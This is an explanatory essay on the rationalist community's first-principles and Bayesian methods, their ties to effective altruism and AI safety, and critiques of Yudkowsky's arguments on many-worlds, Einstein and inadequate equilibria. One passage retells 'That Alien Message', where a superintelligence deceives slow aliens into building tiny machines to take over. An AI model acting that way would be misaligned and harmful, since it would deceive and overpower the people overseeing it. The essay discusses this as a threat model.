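# The Rationalist Community's First-Principles Method and Its Links to AI Safety and Effective Altruism

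## Who are the rationalists, and what do AI safety and effective altruism mean?

The rationalist community is a movement of people who study how to reason well and try to live by what they find. It formed in the late 2000s around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI), and LessWrong, the internet forum he founded. Most of its activity happens online, but it also has a close-knit offline scene in the San Francisco Bay Area. It overlaps with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and with AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI. Many people belong to two of the three. Many of them believe that an AI much more capable than humans could kill everybody, a conclusion Yudkowsky reached by argument long before anyone had a system to test it on.

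Insiders describe the community in similar terms. In *What is Astral Codex Ten?*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls it a mostly online subculture whose members work together to tell truth from falsehood, using probability theory, cognitive science and AI. The wiki entry *Rationality community* on the EA Forum, effective altruists' main discussion site, also lists existential risk among the community's interests, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster.

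The name "rationalist" misleads people who know some philosophy, because Descartes and Leibniz were rationalists in an older sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rationalism vs. Empiricism* (2004), philosophical rationalists hold that we gain some of our concepts and knowledge independently of sense experience, while empiricists trace all of it back to the senses. Most LessWrong readers would probably side with the empiricists here, since they want people to change their beliefs when the evidence changes. But they share Descartes's confidence that argument can reach conclusions well beyond what anyone has observed.

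### The people and the organisations

Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of blog essays on probability, bias, science and AI, mostly between 2006 and 2009. LessWrong's welcome page still sends newcomers to them first. He also wrote a very long Harry Potter fan fiction about a boy who applies the same ideas to magic. In a 2013 survey, a quarter of the forum's users said they had found the site through that story.

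The economist Robin Hanson shared a blog with Yudkowsky in those early years. Hanson has worked on prediction markets since 1988, according to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*. In these markets, people bet on future events, and the price serves as a forecast. Scott Alexander is the pen name of a psychiatrist whose blogs, *Slate Star Codex* and then *Astral Codex Ten*, brought the community many of its later readers.

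Yudkowsky's organisation is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI (2025) writes that from 2000 until about 2022 it mainly did technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe. It has since turned to warning the public and governments. Its president is Nate Soares, who previously worked at Microsoft and Google, according to the *Media Kit* for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky.

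The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches the community's techniques in person. In one of them, "double crux", two people who disagree look for a single claim that would change either person's mind if they turned out to be wrong about it. Between 2012 and early 2020 CFAR ran about sixty workshops of four and a half days each, then declared "narrative bankruptcy" and stopped. It started again in 2025. In a CFAR fundraising post, Anna Salamon, who leads the organisation, writes that about 1,900 people have attended a workshop or a longer programme. Some of them went on to work at MIRI.

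The forum belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that also runs the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site for technical research. Lightcone also runs Lighthaven, a conference campus of about 30,000 square feet in Berkeley.

### Probability as a degree of belief

The forum's members use "rationality" to mean both forming accurate beliefs and making decisions that advance your goals. LessWrong tells newcomers that there are laws of thought "no less ironclad than the law of physics". The laws members have in mind come mostly from probability theory.

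Many people learn probability as a frequency, such as a fair coin landing heads half the time. Rationalists follow the Bayesian school of statistics and use probability for degrees of belief as well, so they will give a number to the chance of a nuclear war this century, even though the century can't be repeated to measure a frequency. In *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, Yudkowsky compares this kind of probability to a fixed amount of clay shared out among the possible outcomes, where putting more on one outcome means taking it from another.

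These numbers are meaningful only if they are calibrated, which means they match how often the person is right. In Yudkowsky's account, you should say "98% certain" only if you could answer a hundred similar, equally hard questions and get about two wrong. Someone who says "90%" but is right seven times in ten is badly calibrated, even if they sincerely felt that certain.

The essay also gives a way to score forecasts. Suppose a light can flash red, green or blue. A forecaster gives green a 60% chance on the first flash and, if green comes up, gives blue a 25% chance on the second. This is equivalent to giving green then blue a 15% chance, so the total score should be the same either way. Yudkowsky argues that only the logarithm of the probability has this property, because log 0.60 plus log 0.25 equals log 0.15. Under this rule, forecasters get their best average score by reporting exactly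 what they believe. A forecaster who gave zero probability to what happened scores minus infinity.

Bayes' theorem is the rule for changing a probability when evidence arrives. For example, if 1% of people have a disease, and a test comes back positive for 90% of those who have it and 9% of those who don't, then a patient who tests positive has about a 9% chance of being ill.

The answer is about 9%, though many people first say something near 90%. Of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 90 of those test positive. The other 9,900 are healthy, but 891 of them also test positive. So only 90 of the 981 people who test positive are sick.

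With H for the hypothesis (the patient is ill), E for the evidence (the positive test) and the upright bar for "given", the same calculation reads:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / [P(E|H) × P(H) + P(E|not H) × P(not H)]

= 0.90 × 0.01 / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 0.092

P(H), here 1%, is the prior, the probability you gave the claim before counting this piece of evidence. Moving from the prior to the new figure is called Bayesian updating.

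The calculation is quicker in odds. The odds that the patient is ill start at 1 to 99. A sick person is ten times as likely as a healthy one to test positive (90% against 9%), so a positive result multiplies the first number by ten, giving 10 to 99, or about 9% again. A second positive result makes it 100 to 99, slightly better than even. A third makes it 1,000 to 99, or about 91%. So a few pieces of moderately good evidence can move someone from strong doubt to high confidence, provided that the pieces are independent. Three positive results from one contaminated sample, for example, are worth about as much as one.

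Bayes' theorem is easier to apply in medicine, where researchers can estimate the probabilities by counting patients. There are no comparable data on civilisations that built machines smarter than themselves, so the prior and the other two numbers must come from someone's judgement. The theorem can only make those judgements consistent with each other. Yudkowsky acknowledges that, although the theorems follow inevitably from their axioms, people disagree about when they apply and how to use them on real problems. He adds that his own answers do not represent a consensus among Bayesian researchers.

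### Expected value and effective altruism

Rationalists use expected value to turn probabilities into decisions. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a friend offers you $10 if a die lands on six, and you pay $1 if it doesn't. You will lose five times in six, but the expected value is (1/6 × $10) − (5/6 × $1), or about 83 cents a throw. If you take the bet often enough, you will almost certainly make money.

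People are surprisingly bad at reasoning about probability, even when the arithmetic is simple. Yudkowsky describes a 1966 experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards asked people to guess the colours of a series of cards. The cards came in random order, and 70% were blue and the rest red. The best policy is to guess "blue" every time and be right 70% of the time. The subjects instead guessed "blue" about 70% of the time, a strategy that is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Paying them a nickel for each correct guess raised the share of "blue" guesses only to about 76%. Results like this are a large part of why rationalists think reasoning is a skill people need to practise.

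Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Its best-known thinkers are the philosophers Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill. The movement took some of its habits of thought from the Sequences. Effective altruists try to be impartial, valuing a stranger's life on another continent as much as a neighbour's. Their causes include improving global health, protecting the welfare of farmed animals and preventing large catastrophes.

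Effective altruists use expected value to compare these very different causes. By that measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million people is worth as much as saving a thousand people for certain, so if the long shot costs less, it is the better choice. Some people are uncomfortable with that conclusion, especially as the probabilities shrink and the stakes grow.

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. If humanity survives for even a small fraction of the time that a typical mammal species does, most of the people who will ever live have not been born yet. Anyone who counts their lives as equal to present ones will put an enormous value on slightly reducing the chance of extinction. Many effective altruists are not longtermists and donate to fight malaria, and plenty of rationalists don't consider themselves effective altruists.

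### AI safety, alignment and superintelligence

Most longtermists consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity's survival. They worry about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task. AI safety in the broad sense also covers more ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice and help for fraudsters, but the part of the field that rationalists helped start deals mainly with catastrophes that very capable systems could cause.

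The central problem of AI safety is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Some definitions refer to human interests instead. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, from the University of Texas, describes the problem as how to keep the actions of advanced AIs in line with humans' interests. An AI that helped its owner seize control of a country would be aligned under the first definition but not the second.

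MIRI takes one of the starkest positions in the field. It says that alignment is not on track to be solved in time, that human extinction is the default outcome, and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether until the problem is solved. Many AI safety researchers, including those who work inside AI companies, have not drawn that conclusion. The reviewer who covered Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, did not draw it either and called the book's central thesis unproven. In the reviewer's view, the thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists, and the book could not settle any of these questions.

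### From 2000 to 2026

- 2000: Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the organisation that became MIRI. Its goal at the time, MIRI notes, was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had decided that alignment would be a problem, and the research changed direction.
- 2006 to 2009: Hanson and Yudkowsky launched the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006, by the EA Forum's account. In early 2009 Yudkowsky used his essays from it as the first content of LessWrong.
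- About 2011: The founders of several young charities and research groups settled on the name "effective altruism".
- 2014: The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which took the argument about AI to a much wider academic and business audience.
- 2025: In April a group of forecasters released *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that drew more than nine million views, according to Lightcone Infrastructure, which built the website. In September Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list, MIRI reports, and journalists tended either to praise it as essential or to dismiss it.
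- 2026: MIRI carried on campaigning. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) lists six new papers from its governance team and a planned debate at Yale on whether to ban superintelligence, which became a fireside chat when the opponent's travel fell through. CFAR was recruiting again too: Davis_Kingsley and pregreene, in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, invited people to a Bay Area workshop starting on 30 September.

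In a little over 25 years, an argument that a few people worked out largely from general principles became the subject of a bestselling book and the basis for demands on governments. How does the method behind it work? How did rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers come to share so many people, ideas and funders? Does the method deserve the trust they have placed in it?

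## What does it mean to reason from first principles?

First-principles reasoning means deriving a conclusion from a few general claims and a causal model, without relying on track records, expert surveys or direct experiments. An engineer reasons this way when she rejects a design for a perpetual motion machine without building it, because it would violate conservation of energy. This is uncontroversial because a huge number of experiments support the law. People object when rationalists use the same style of reasoning to draw conclusions about things nobody has built or observed from general claims about probability and intelligence.

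Rationalists tend to dislike the suggestion that they just sit and think. Ozy Brennan, a blogger who has followed the community since its essays ran on Hanson's blog, writes that they are "quite empiricist". Much of what they do supports this. They bet on their forecasts and keep score. After many famous psychology findings failed to replicate, finding statistical flaws in published studies became a mark of a good rationalist. Critics, including some on LessWrong, are less convinced. When LessWrong reran Yudkowsky's essay *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality*, a commenter asked how anyone could make sure that the calculation he recommends isn't itself "armchair reasoning".

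Both descriptions are accurate, because rationalists check their beliefs against evidence where they can and reason from first principles on questions where there is little evidence yet. For a long time, AI catastrophe was one of those questions with little evidence. In his essays of 2007 and 2008, Yudkowsky set out a theory of why a careful person could sometimes answer such questions correctly anyway.

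### Science or Bayes?

In *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality* (May 2008), Yudkowsky describes science, meaning its ideal rules rather than scientists' everyday practice, as a system for getting reliable knowledge out of unreliable people. The first scientists had seen Aristotle's plausible arguments fail, so they agreed to let experiments decide instead of trusting plausible arguments of their own. A physicist can be irrationally attached to a pet theory and still do useful work, because the only way to win is to make a new prediction, test it and have other people get the same result. Yudkowsky compares this to the libertarian case for markets, which also aim to get good results out of flawed people.

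The rule has a drawback. In Yudkowsky's view, someone who does the probability calculation correctly will get the rational answer from existing evidence, but under the rules of science they can't claim to be right until they have set up a decisive experiment. The rules also give credit for a successful prediction to whichever theory made it first, although Bayes' theorem has no term for which theory came first. A later theory that explains the same results more simply therefore gets no credit until it predicts something different.

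So someone who calculated correctly could sometimes reach the answer before science did. Yudkowsky wanted a clear example, so in the preceding essay, *The Dilemma*, he used the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

Physicists describe a particle with a wavefunction, a mathematical object that can include several possibilities at once, such as an electron being both here and there. An equation determines how the wavefunction changes over time. But when a physicist measures the electron, she finds it in one place. In the traditional account, which Yudkowsky calls the Copenhagen interpretation, the measurement makes the wavefunction collapse to a single result. In the many-worlds interpretation, the wavefunction never collapses. The equation also applies to the measuring device and the physicist, so she finds the electron here in one branch and there in another. The two branches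 stop affecting each other in any way she could notice.

The two accounts give the same predictions for the experiments physicists can do today. Yudkowsky grants that physicists obey the rules of science correctly when they reject many-worlds because it is newer, predicts nothing new, and comes with an enormous number of worlds that nobody can see. But he thinks the rules give the wrong answer. In his view, the simplest equations that fit all the evidence have no special exception for large objects, so collapse is an additional rule that no observation requires. He insists that this is "strict simplicity," which you could measure by writing both theories as computer programs and counting the lines of code. The extra worlds add no lines, since they follow from the equations.

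Scott Alexander has defended the same way of choosing between theories with the example of dinosaur fossils. The Devil could have planted them all, and no excavation could prove that he didn't, yet we all prefer the theory that dinosaurs existed. In *More Intuition-Building On Non-Empirical Science* (2019), Alexander applies this to quantum mechanics. He argues that a good theory has as few extra moving parts as possible, however many objects it implies, and that wavefunction collapse is an extra part, which many-worlds does without. A physicist in the comments accepted the lessons of the post's first two stories but denied that the one about many-worlds followed.

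The dinosaur example shows that everybody uses simplicity to choose between some theories that no experiment can separate, but it's much less clear that simplicity settles this case. Quantum mechanics uses the Born rule to give the odds of each result, for example 90% here and 10% there. If both branches are real, why should the physicist expect to find the electron here nine times as often? In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Decoherence is Simple*, one reader thought collapse theories at least gave a coherent account of the rule. Another replied that they merely assume it, and that a believer in many worlds can assume it too. If that's right, both programs need extra lines for the rule, and *The Dilemma* doesn't include either program or a count of their lines.

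Some physicists also reject the choice Yudkowsky offers. One of his early readers pointed out that Carlton Caves, Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack, who apply Bayesian ideas to quantum mechanics about as thoroughly as anyone, all reject many-worlds. A commenter on the 2008 essay's rerun complained that almost nobody believes in the faster-than-light collapse that Yudkowsky ridicules. Supporters of many-worlds, such as the physicist David Deutsch, often compare it to Copernicus's astronomy because both arrive at a larger universe by applying Occam's razor to the facts. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who works on quantum computing, disputes the comparison in *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*. Even Alexander, who defends Yudkowsky in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*, calls the charge about quantum mechanics "potentially the strongest" of four charges of overconfidence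 against him.

Yudkowsky chose many-worlds because he thought that in physics the right answer would be beyond dispute. Many-worlds may well be true, but people who understand both the physics and the probability theory still dispute it. Their disagreement should worry anyone who wants to use the same method on economics or AI, where it's far harder to say which hypothesis is simplest.

### Yudkowsky's own warning

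These essays are not a licence to ignore experiments. Yudkowsky writes in *The Dilemma* that people once thought the wise could discover the secrets of the universe by thinking alone, and that people in armchairs trying to be deep "just drift off into never-never land". If elegance were enough to overturn a successful theory, people would soon add angels to every theory on the grounds that angels are more elegant.

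Yudkowsky gives the example of Robert Aumann, a Nobel laureate who proved a theorem about disagreement between Bayesian reasoners. Aumann also helped a project that tested whether the Torah contains hidden prophecies and concluded that it had failed to confirm any. Yudkowsky doubts that telling Aumann he could now forget about the experimental method would do him any good, and most scientists are not as good as Aumann. Yudkowsky concludes that letting Bayesian reasoning override the verdict of science is "not a trivial step".

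The two essays don't provide a way to tell when you have done the calculation correctly. Readers of the rerun repeatedly raised this problem. One asked what happens if you are bad at estimating priors, or too unimaginative to think of the likely alternatives. Another observed that a person who wants to promote hypothesis A can bring up only the considerations that make A look good, and then update on them correctly. A third thought Yudkowsky had left out the social side of science. Scientists have to convince sceptical experts, who start from different priors and have no reason to accept anyone else's.

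An experiment helps with all of these problems because its result doesn't depend on who was imaginative or honest. Yudkowsky says much of this himself, but he still ends the 2008 essay by asking whether his readers are going to believe in collapse after all, or whether they think they're "smarter than that". LessWrong collects both essays in a sequence called *Science and Rationality*. The title of a later essay in it, *Faster Than Science*, suggests that he leans towards reasoning ahead of experiment.

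### How much evidence does it take to find a theory?

Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits. Each bit doubles the odds in favour of a claim, so ten bits multiply them by 1,024. The positive test in the last section multiplied the odds by ten, which is about 3.3 bits.

In *Einstein’s Arrogance* (2007) he asks how many bits you would need to pick the right hypothesis out of 100 million. If they all start out equally likely, the arithmetic looks like this:

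| Bits of evidence | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the right hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.000001% |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1% |
| 26 | about 67 million | 40% |
| 27 | about 134 million | 57% |
| 34 | about 17 billion | 99.4% |

A wrong hypothesis passes a 20-bit test only once in a million times, but with 100 million hypotheses, about a hundred wrong ones will still pass. It takes about 27 bits of evidence before the right answer is more likely than not, and just seven more bits to raise its probability above 99%.

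Yudkowsky uses this to defend a notorious remark of Einstein's. In 1919 the astronomer Arthur Eddington led expeditions to observe a solar eclipse and test general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the observations didn't match, he answered that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky argues that Einstein already had strong evidence for the theory, even though the remark sounds as if he didn't care about evidence. There are a vast number of possible equations, and he couldn't have singled out the right ones without enough evidence. It would be a strange coincidence if he had just enough to find the theory but too little to be confident in it, say 29.5 bits for a theory that takes 29.3 bits to locate. He probably had much more than he needed, because human brains waste most of the evidence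 they receive.

One objection is that Einstein might have been lucky. According to a comment that another reader credits to Robin Hanson, most theorists think they have the right theory and most of them are wrong, so Einstein could be one of the few who happened to be right. If 100 million people each wrote down a different hypothesis at random, one of them would be right without any evidence, and we would remember that person and forget the rest.

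The history of general relativity partly supports each side. Einstein published the wrong equations for gravity in 1913 and defended them for about two years, so his confidence was not a perfect guide. But by late 1915, four years before Eddington's eclipse observations, he knew that his final equations explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't. This evidence was strong, though old, and Yudkowsky is right that old evidence counts.

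However, the argument works only in hindsight, because it starts from the fact that general relativity turned out to be correct. One reader, who admitted to being confused, asked how to use the essay to guess in advance which confident theorists would see their predictions fail. The arithmetic doesn't help with that. Someone who feels certain about the future of AI can't yet point to having been right as evidence that they had good reasons.

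### The perfect reasoner

The table assumes that every hypothesis starts out equally likely, which is almost never true. Yudkowsky's ideal method for setting priors is Solomonoff induction, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. You treat every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what is producing your observations, and each additional bit of length halves a program's weight. Then you discard the programs whose output doesn't match what you have seen, and use the weights of the rest to predict the next observation.

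Suppose you have seen the digits 01 repeated fifty times. A short program that prints "01" forever fits this sequence, and so does a longer one that stores all hundred digits, prints them, and then prints only zeros. If the second program is 80 bits longer, this quantitative form of Occam's razor gives it about a trillion-trillionth of the first program's starting weight, so you should bet heavily that the next digits are 01.

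Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method can tell which of them will ever produce an output. One commenter on the rerun also pointed out that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, so two people can both use Solomonoff's rule and have different priors.

The usual answer is that a program of fixed length can translate any language into any other, so the disagreement between languages is limited and enough data will overwhelm it. This works only if the theories predict different observations. When two theories predict exactly the same observations, no amount of data can change the odds between them. Many-worlds and collapse are close to being such a pair, so Yudkowsky's best example is one where the choice of language could matter most.

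### That Alien Message

Even if nobody can reason perfectly, a superintelligence might come much closer than we do. Yudkowsky illustrates this in a short story, *That Alien Message*, set in a world like ours but with an average IQ of 140. The stars there begin to change brightness, one each second, becoming either 256 times brighter or dimmer. The changes are evenly spaced only when seen from Earth. People treat them as a string of bits, and after about five hours they notice that the pattern roughly repeats every 16,384 bits, like the rows of a picture. The changes stop after 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows with 32 bits in each cell. The full message takes a month and a half to arrive and is half a megabyte, less than a typical phone photo.

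After some years of work, the physicists and cryptographers have two leading explanations. The grid may depict objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another, or it may come from a cellular automaton, a simple program that updates a grid cell by cell. Occasionally somebody shows brilliant students only the first 32 rows and has them predict the other 224. Both explanations do well on this test.

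A second grid arrives ten years after the first. Within 128 bits, the physicists can tell that it fits small movements of objects in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like what the automaton theories predicted. The third grid contains information about acceleration, which leads them to make a major revision to their physics. By the fifth, they have worked out most of the laws of an alien universe from a few frames of video, and they see almost exactly what they expected.

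The aliens turn out to be rather stupid and extremely slow. In three days for the aliens, which is half a billion years for humanity, humans learn the aliens' psychology, talk their way onto the alien internet, and get an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that produce tiny machines. The humans represent a superintelligence, and the aliens represent us.

The physicists can't run experiments of their own, but they do a lot of testing rather than relying on reasoning alone. They hide data from themselves, make predictions and throw out the theory that fails.

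The moral Yudkowsky draws is that even Einstein used only a tiny fraction of the information in his observations. He then makes a much bolder claim. A superintelligence looking through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. It might still prefer Newton's mechanics, but Einstein's theory would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". (Three is a natural number to choose, since two frames give you the apple's speed and you need a third to see that the speed is changing.)

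### Could you get general relativity from an apple?

A computational physicist who writes as titotal addressed this claim in 2023, in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* titotal concedes that a superintelligence could probably work out from a few frames that there are objects, that they exist in three dimensions and that the apple is accelerating. But the returns diminish quickly, and after 2,000 frames of the same fall, the next one adds almost no information.

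The bigger problem is that the frames don't isolate the relevant variables. Under Newton's law, all masses attract each other, but a video of an apple shows only that it accelerates downwards, which could have many causes. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground could pull on everything with a constant force, or apples could have some invisible property like electric charge. To reach Newton's explanation, the AI has to suppose there's an object out of view about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything it can see, which is a bad hypothesis by Occam's razor.

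Would two apples help? Take apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart. Newton's law gives the force between them:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

Dividing by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. In ten seconds, with no other forces acting, each apple would move

½ × 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ × 10² ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ metres,

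or 1.3 nanometres. If a pixel covers a millimetre of the scene, that's about a millionth of a pixel. The acceleration in titotal's post is ten times too small, apparently because it leaves out the division by 0.1 kg, and so its apples take five days to collide when they should take a little over one. This makes no difference to the argument. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of about 0.02 newtons, billions of times stronger than the attraction, and the AI doesn't know what wind is. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, he needed 160-kilogram balls, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

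If the frames can't establish Newton's law, they can't show that Einstein's is better. For an apple falling to the ground, the two theories' predictions differ by about one part in a billion. Physicists came to favor Einstein's theory because of evidence from Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the Sun, and the frames show neither.

Several commenters thought titotal had misunderstood what a superintelligence would do. One pointed out that Newton's law and general relativity both fit the apple, so the frames aren't evidence for Newton over Einstein either. Newton's theory may seem simpler to us because we learn it at school, and Einstein's equation is short to someone who knows the geometry of curved spaces well. When titotal objected that Newton's law takes far less code to simulate, the commenter answered that this confuses a theory that is quick to compute with one that is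 brief to state, and that Solomonoff induction favours only brevity.

In the end titotal accepted part of this. General relativity may well be the simpler theory for somebody who already knows about electromagnetism and special relativity, as Einstein did, but an AI with three frames doesn't know about either. The commenter declined to defend the claim about three frames.

Another commenter raised a problem for both sides. A hypothesis has to explain how the laws of physics lead to these particular pixels, so it must also describe a camera, a planet and an apple. These "bridge rules" are much longer than the laws of physics. A Solomonoff reasoner might therefore prefer a world with stranger physics and a simpler route from there to the picture.

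The post attacks a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made. On titotal's reading, the AI would give general relativity a decently high probability after seeing one frame of an apple and one of some grass. Yudkowsky wrote only that it would be considering the theory by the third frame and "might guess it" from the first. That weaker claim is plausible, mostly because a mind that could go through every short theory would consider general relativity before seeing any frames. But to build anything with the theory, it would also have to know that the theory is true, which requires the right observations. Yudkowsky accepts this principle, since he writes in the story that a bit gives no information about a quantity it has no correlation with.

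As titotal admits, no real AI would be limited to a few frames of an apple. A system that has read our physics textbooks has the results of centuries of experiments. But the apple example shows that intelligence can't make up for a lack of the right evidence, and this applies to people reasoning about superintelligence as much as to superintelligence itself.

### Does a general theory of reasoning help?

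The disagreement about new predictions came back in 2021, in an online dialogue between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Yudkowsky based much of his pessimism about AI on expected utility theory, a more general form of the expected-value rule. Ngo asked what successful advance predictions the theory had made. He argued that people easily convince themselves that an elegant theory fits the data they already have, and that advance predictions are about the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky replied that general intelligence offers only two major examples to learn from, natural selection and humans, and that we have already seen what both of them did. He said the alternative to reasoning carefully from those examples was to profess humility while relying on some other theory without admitting it. He added that they wouldn't be having the debate if the subject were thermodynamics.

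In the comments, a reader urged Yudkowsky to write down the general method behind his judgements so that other researchers could examine it and try to break it. Ngo objected that trying to agree on high-level principles of knowledge before doing the concrete work has "a very poor track record". He argued that philosophers of science have done very little to improve how scientists work, and that reading the Sequences doesn't make people much better at solving actual problems. In his view, people in almost every field get good by struggling with many specific problems until they develop the right intuitions.

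This is a serious objection to the project of the Sequences, and it comes from someone who takes Yudkowsky's ideas about AI seriously. But Ngo also admitted that his own advice is hard to follow in alignment, where researchers often get no signal that they are on the right track. The reader answered that the people who started the scientific revolution thought a lot about method while working on concrete problems. That is true, but Galileo could get the kind of signal that alignment researchers often lack, because he could test his ideas about falling bodies by rolling a ball down a ramp.

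## When may one person's reasoning overrule the experts?

Most people who can't test a belief themselves ask someone who knows the subject better. This is usually wise, since a layperson who disagrees with most doctors about medicine is probably wrong. Rationalists mostly accept this, but they have argued for years about the exceptions, partly because Yudkowsky reached his conclusions about AI when hardly any AI experts endorsed them.

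### The inside view and the outside view

Suppose you want to predict when you'll finish your Christmas shopping. You could work out a date from the presents you need, the shops you'll visit and your free evenings. This is an inside view, a forecast from a causal model of the particular case. You could also take an outside view and base your forecast on when you finished in other years.

People often expect to finish tasks sooner than they do, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. In a 2002 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked one group to plan their Christmas shopping in detail and another simply to say when they would finish. The planners expected to finish more than a week before Christmas and the others about four days before, but both groups finished about three days before. Students expected to finish their assignments ten days before the deadline and finished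 one day before, although they knew they had usually finished similar work one day before.

The outside view did better here because the students had plenty of similar cases to look back on. It's less helpful when people disagree about which cases are similar. A first-time novelist's chances look very different depending on whether you compare her with everyone who starts a novel or only with people who have already published good short stories.

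### Why would nobody correct the experts?

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about when an outsider can expect to do better than the people in charge. In the first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he argues that this is almost never possible in the stock market. Investment firms hire physicists, give them enormous computers and pay them more when they are right. Anyone who knew that Microsoft's shares were 5% too cheap could make a fortune by buying them, which would push the price up. Economists compare such an opportunity to a $20 bill that has been lying in Grand Central Station for hours, which is probably fake because otherwise someone would have taken it.

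Yudkowsky then asks whether the same reasoning applies to the Bank of Japan, which he thought was damaging the economy by creating too little money:

1. Investors who agreed with him couldn't profit from it, because share prices already reflected the bad policy.
2. They couldn't fix the policy either, because only the bank controls Japan's money supply.
3. The bank's governors could fix it, but they don't get a bonus when the economy grows.

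Nobody who could correct a mistake by the bank stood to gain much by doing so, so a mistake could last for years, but this doesn't show that the bank had made one. Yudkowsky writes that he wouldn't have been surprised to find the bank competent. To decide that it wasn't, he relied on economics bloggers such as Scott Sumner. He had seen some of them predict correctly before, and he found their logic convincing as far as he could follow it.

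Yudkowsky sorts the causes of such failures into three groups. Sometimes the people who make a decision don't benefit from getting it right. Sometimes one side knows something that the other can't check. And sometimes everyone is stuck in a bad equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing alone but all would gain by changing together. For example, scientists may keep publishing in an overpriced journal because employers look for it, and employers look for it because good scientists publish there.

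Aaronson, in *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, agrees that contrarians have a better chance where incentives are this bad, because many experts may know the contrarian is right but be unable to act on it. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2017) shows what happens if you apply the $20-bill argument everywhere. An entrepreneur who built better public transport in American cities would get rich, but none has, so by that argument the cities must already have the best transport they can afford, which Alexander jokingly calls a proof of God's goodness.

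The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. In *Living in an inadequate world*, a later chapter, Yudkowsky warns that careless readers will see inadequacy everywhere. He expects the theory to be most useful to people who refuse to believe in a failure even when they can see it directly.

### Did his examples hold up?

In 2013 the Bank of Japan's new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, began creating money on a huge scale. Yudkowsky reports that real GDP, the country's output adjusted for inflation, had been trending downward but immediately grew by 2.3%. He took this to confirm that a shortage of money had been costing Japan trillions of dollars.

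In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Matthew Barnett (2023) checked the official figures and found that Japan's real GDP had not been falling before 2013, except during the Great Recession. It grew by about 2% in 2013, but Barnett saw no clear change in the trend afterwards. Japan also had no sustained inflation until at least 2022, although the Bank of Japan was aiming for 2% a year.

The new policy may still have been an improvement, and Barnett doesn't deny it. The economist Joe Gagnon, quoted in Equitable Growth's *The Bank of Japan Is Moving Too Slowly in the Right Direction*, thought it had made "enormous progress" while falling well short of its inflation target. Sumner replied to Barnett that it did raise Japan's output for a time, but "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive. So Yudkowsky probably backed the better side, but he exaggerated the cost of the old policy and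 cited a turnaround that the data don't show.

Yudkowsky also had many experts on his side. He notes that Nobel laureates had criticised the bank, and R. Taggart Murphy, in *Rethinking Japan's Deflation Trap* (2016), remembers "a chorus of prominent foreigners" scolding Japan's officials some fifteen years earlier. Choosing between two groups of economists is a much smaller feat than overruling economists as a whole. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when he says that a government will usually try the most mainstream of his ideas. One reader imagined somebody with fifty policy ideas, thirty of them obviously stupid to any expert. If the government tries ten of the fifty and eight succeed, that person's record looks great.

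His other example is his wife, Brienne, who had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter. Sitting in front of a small light box for an hour a day hadn't helped, but a trip to sunny Chile had. Yudkowsky reasoned that she needed more light. He found no published studies of the idea, so he spent about $600 putting up 130 LED bulbs in their home. Her symptoms mostly went away in the first winter and partly in the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights.

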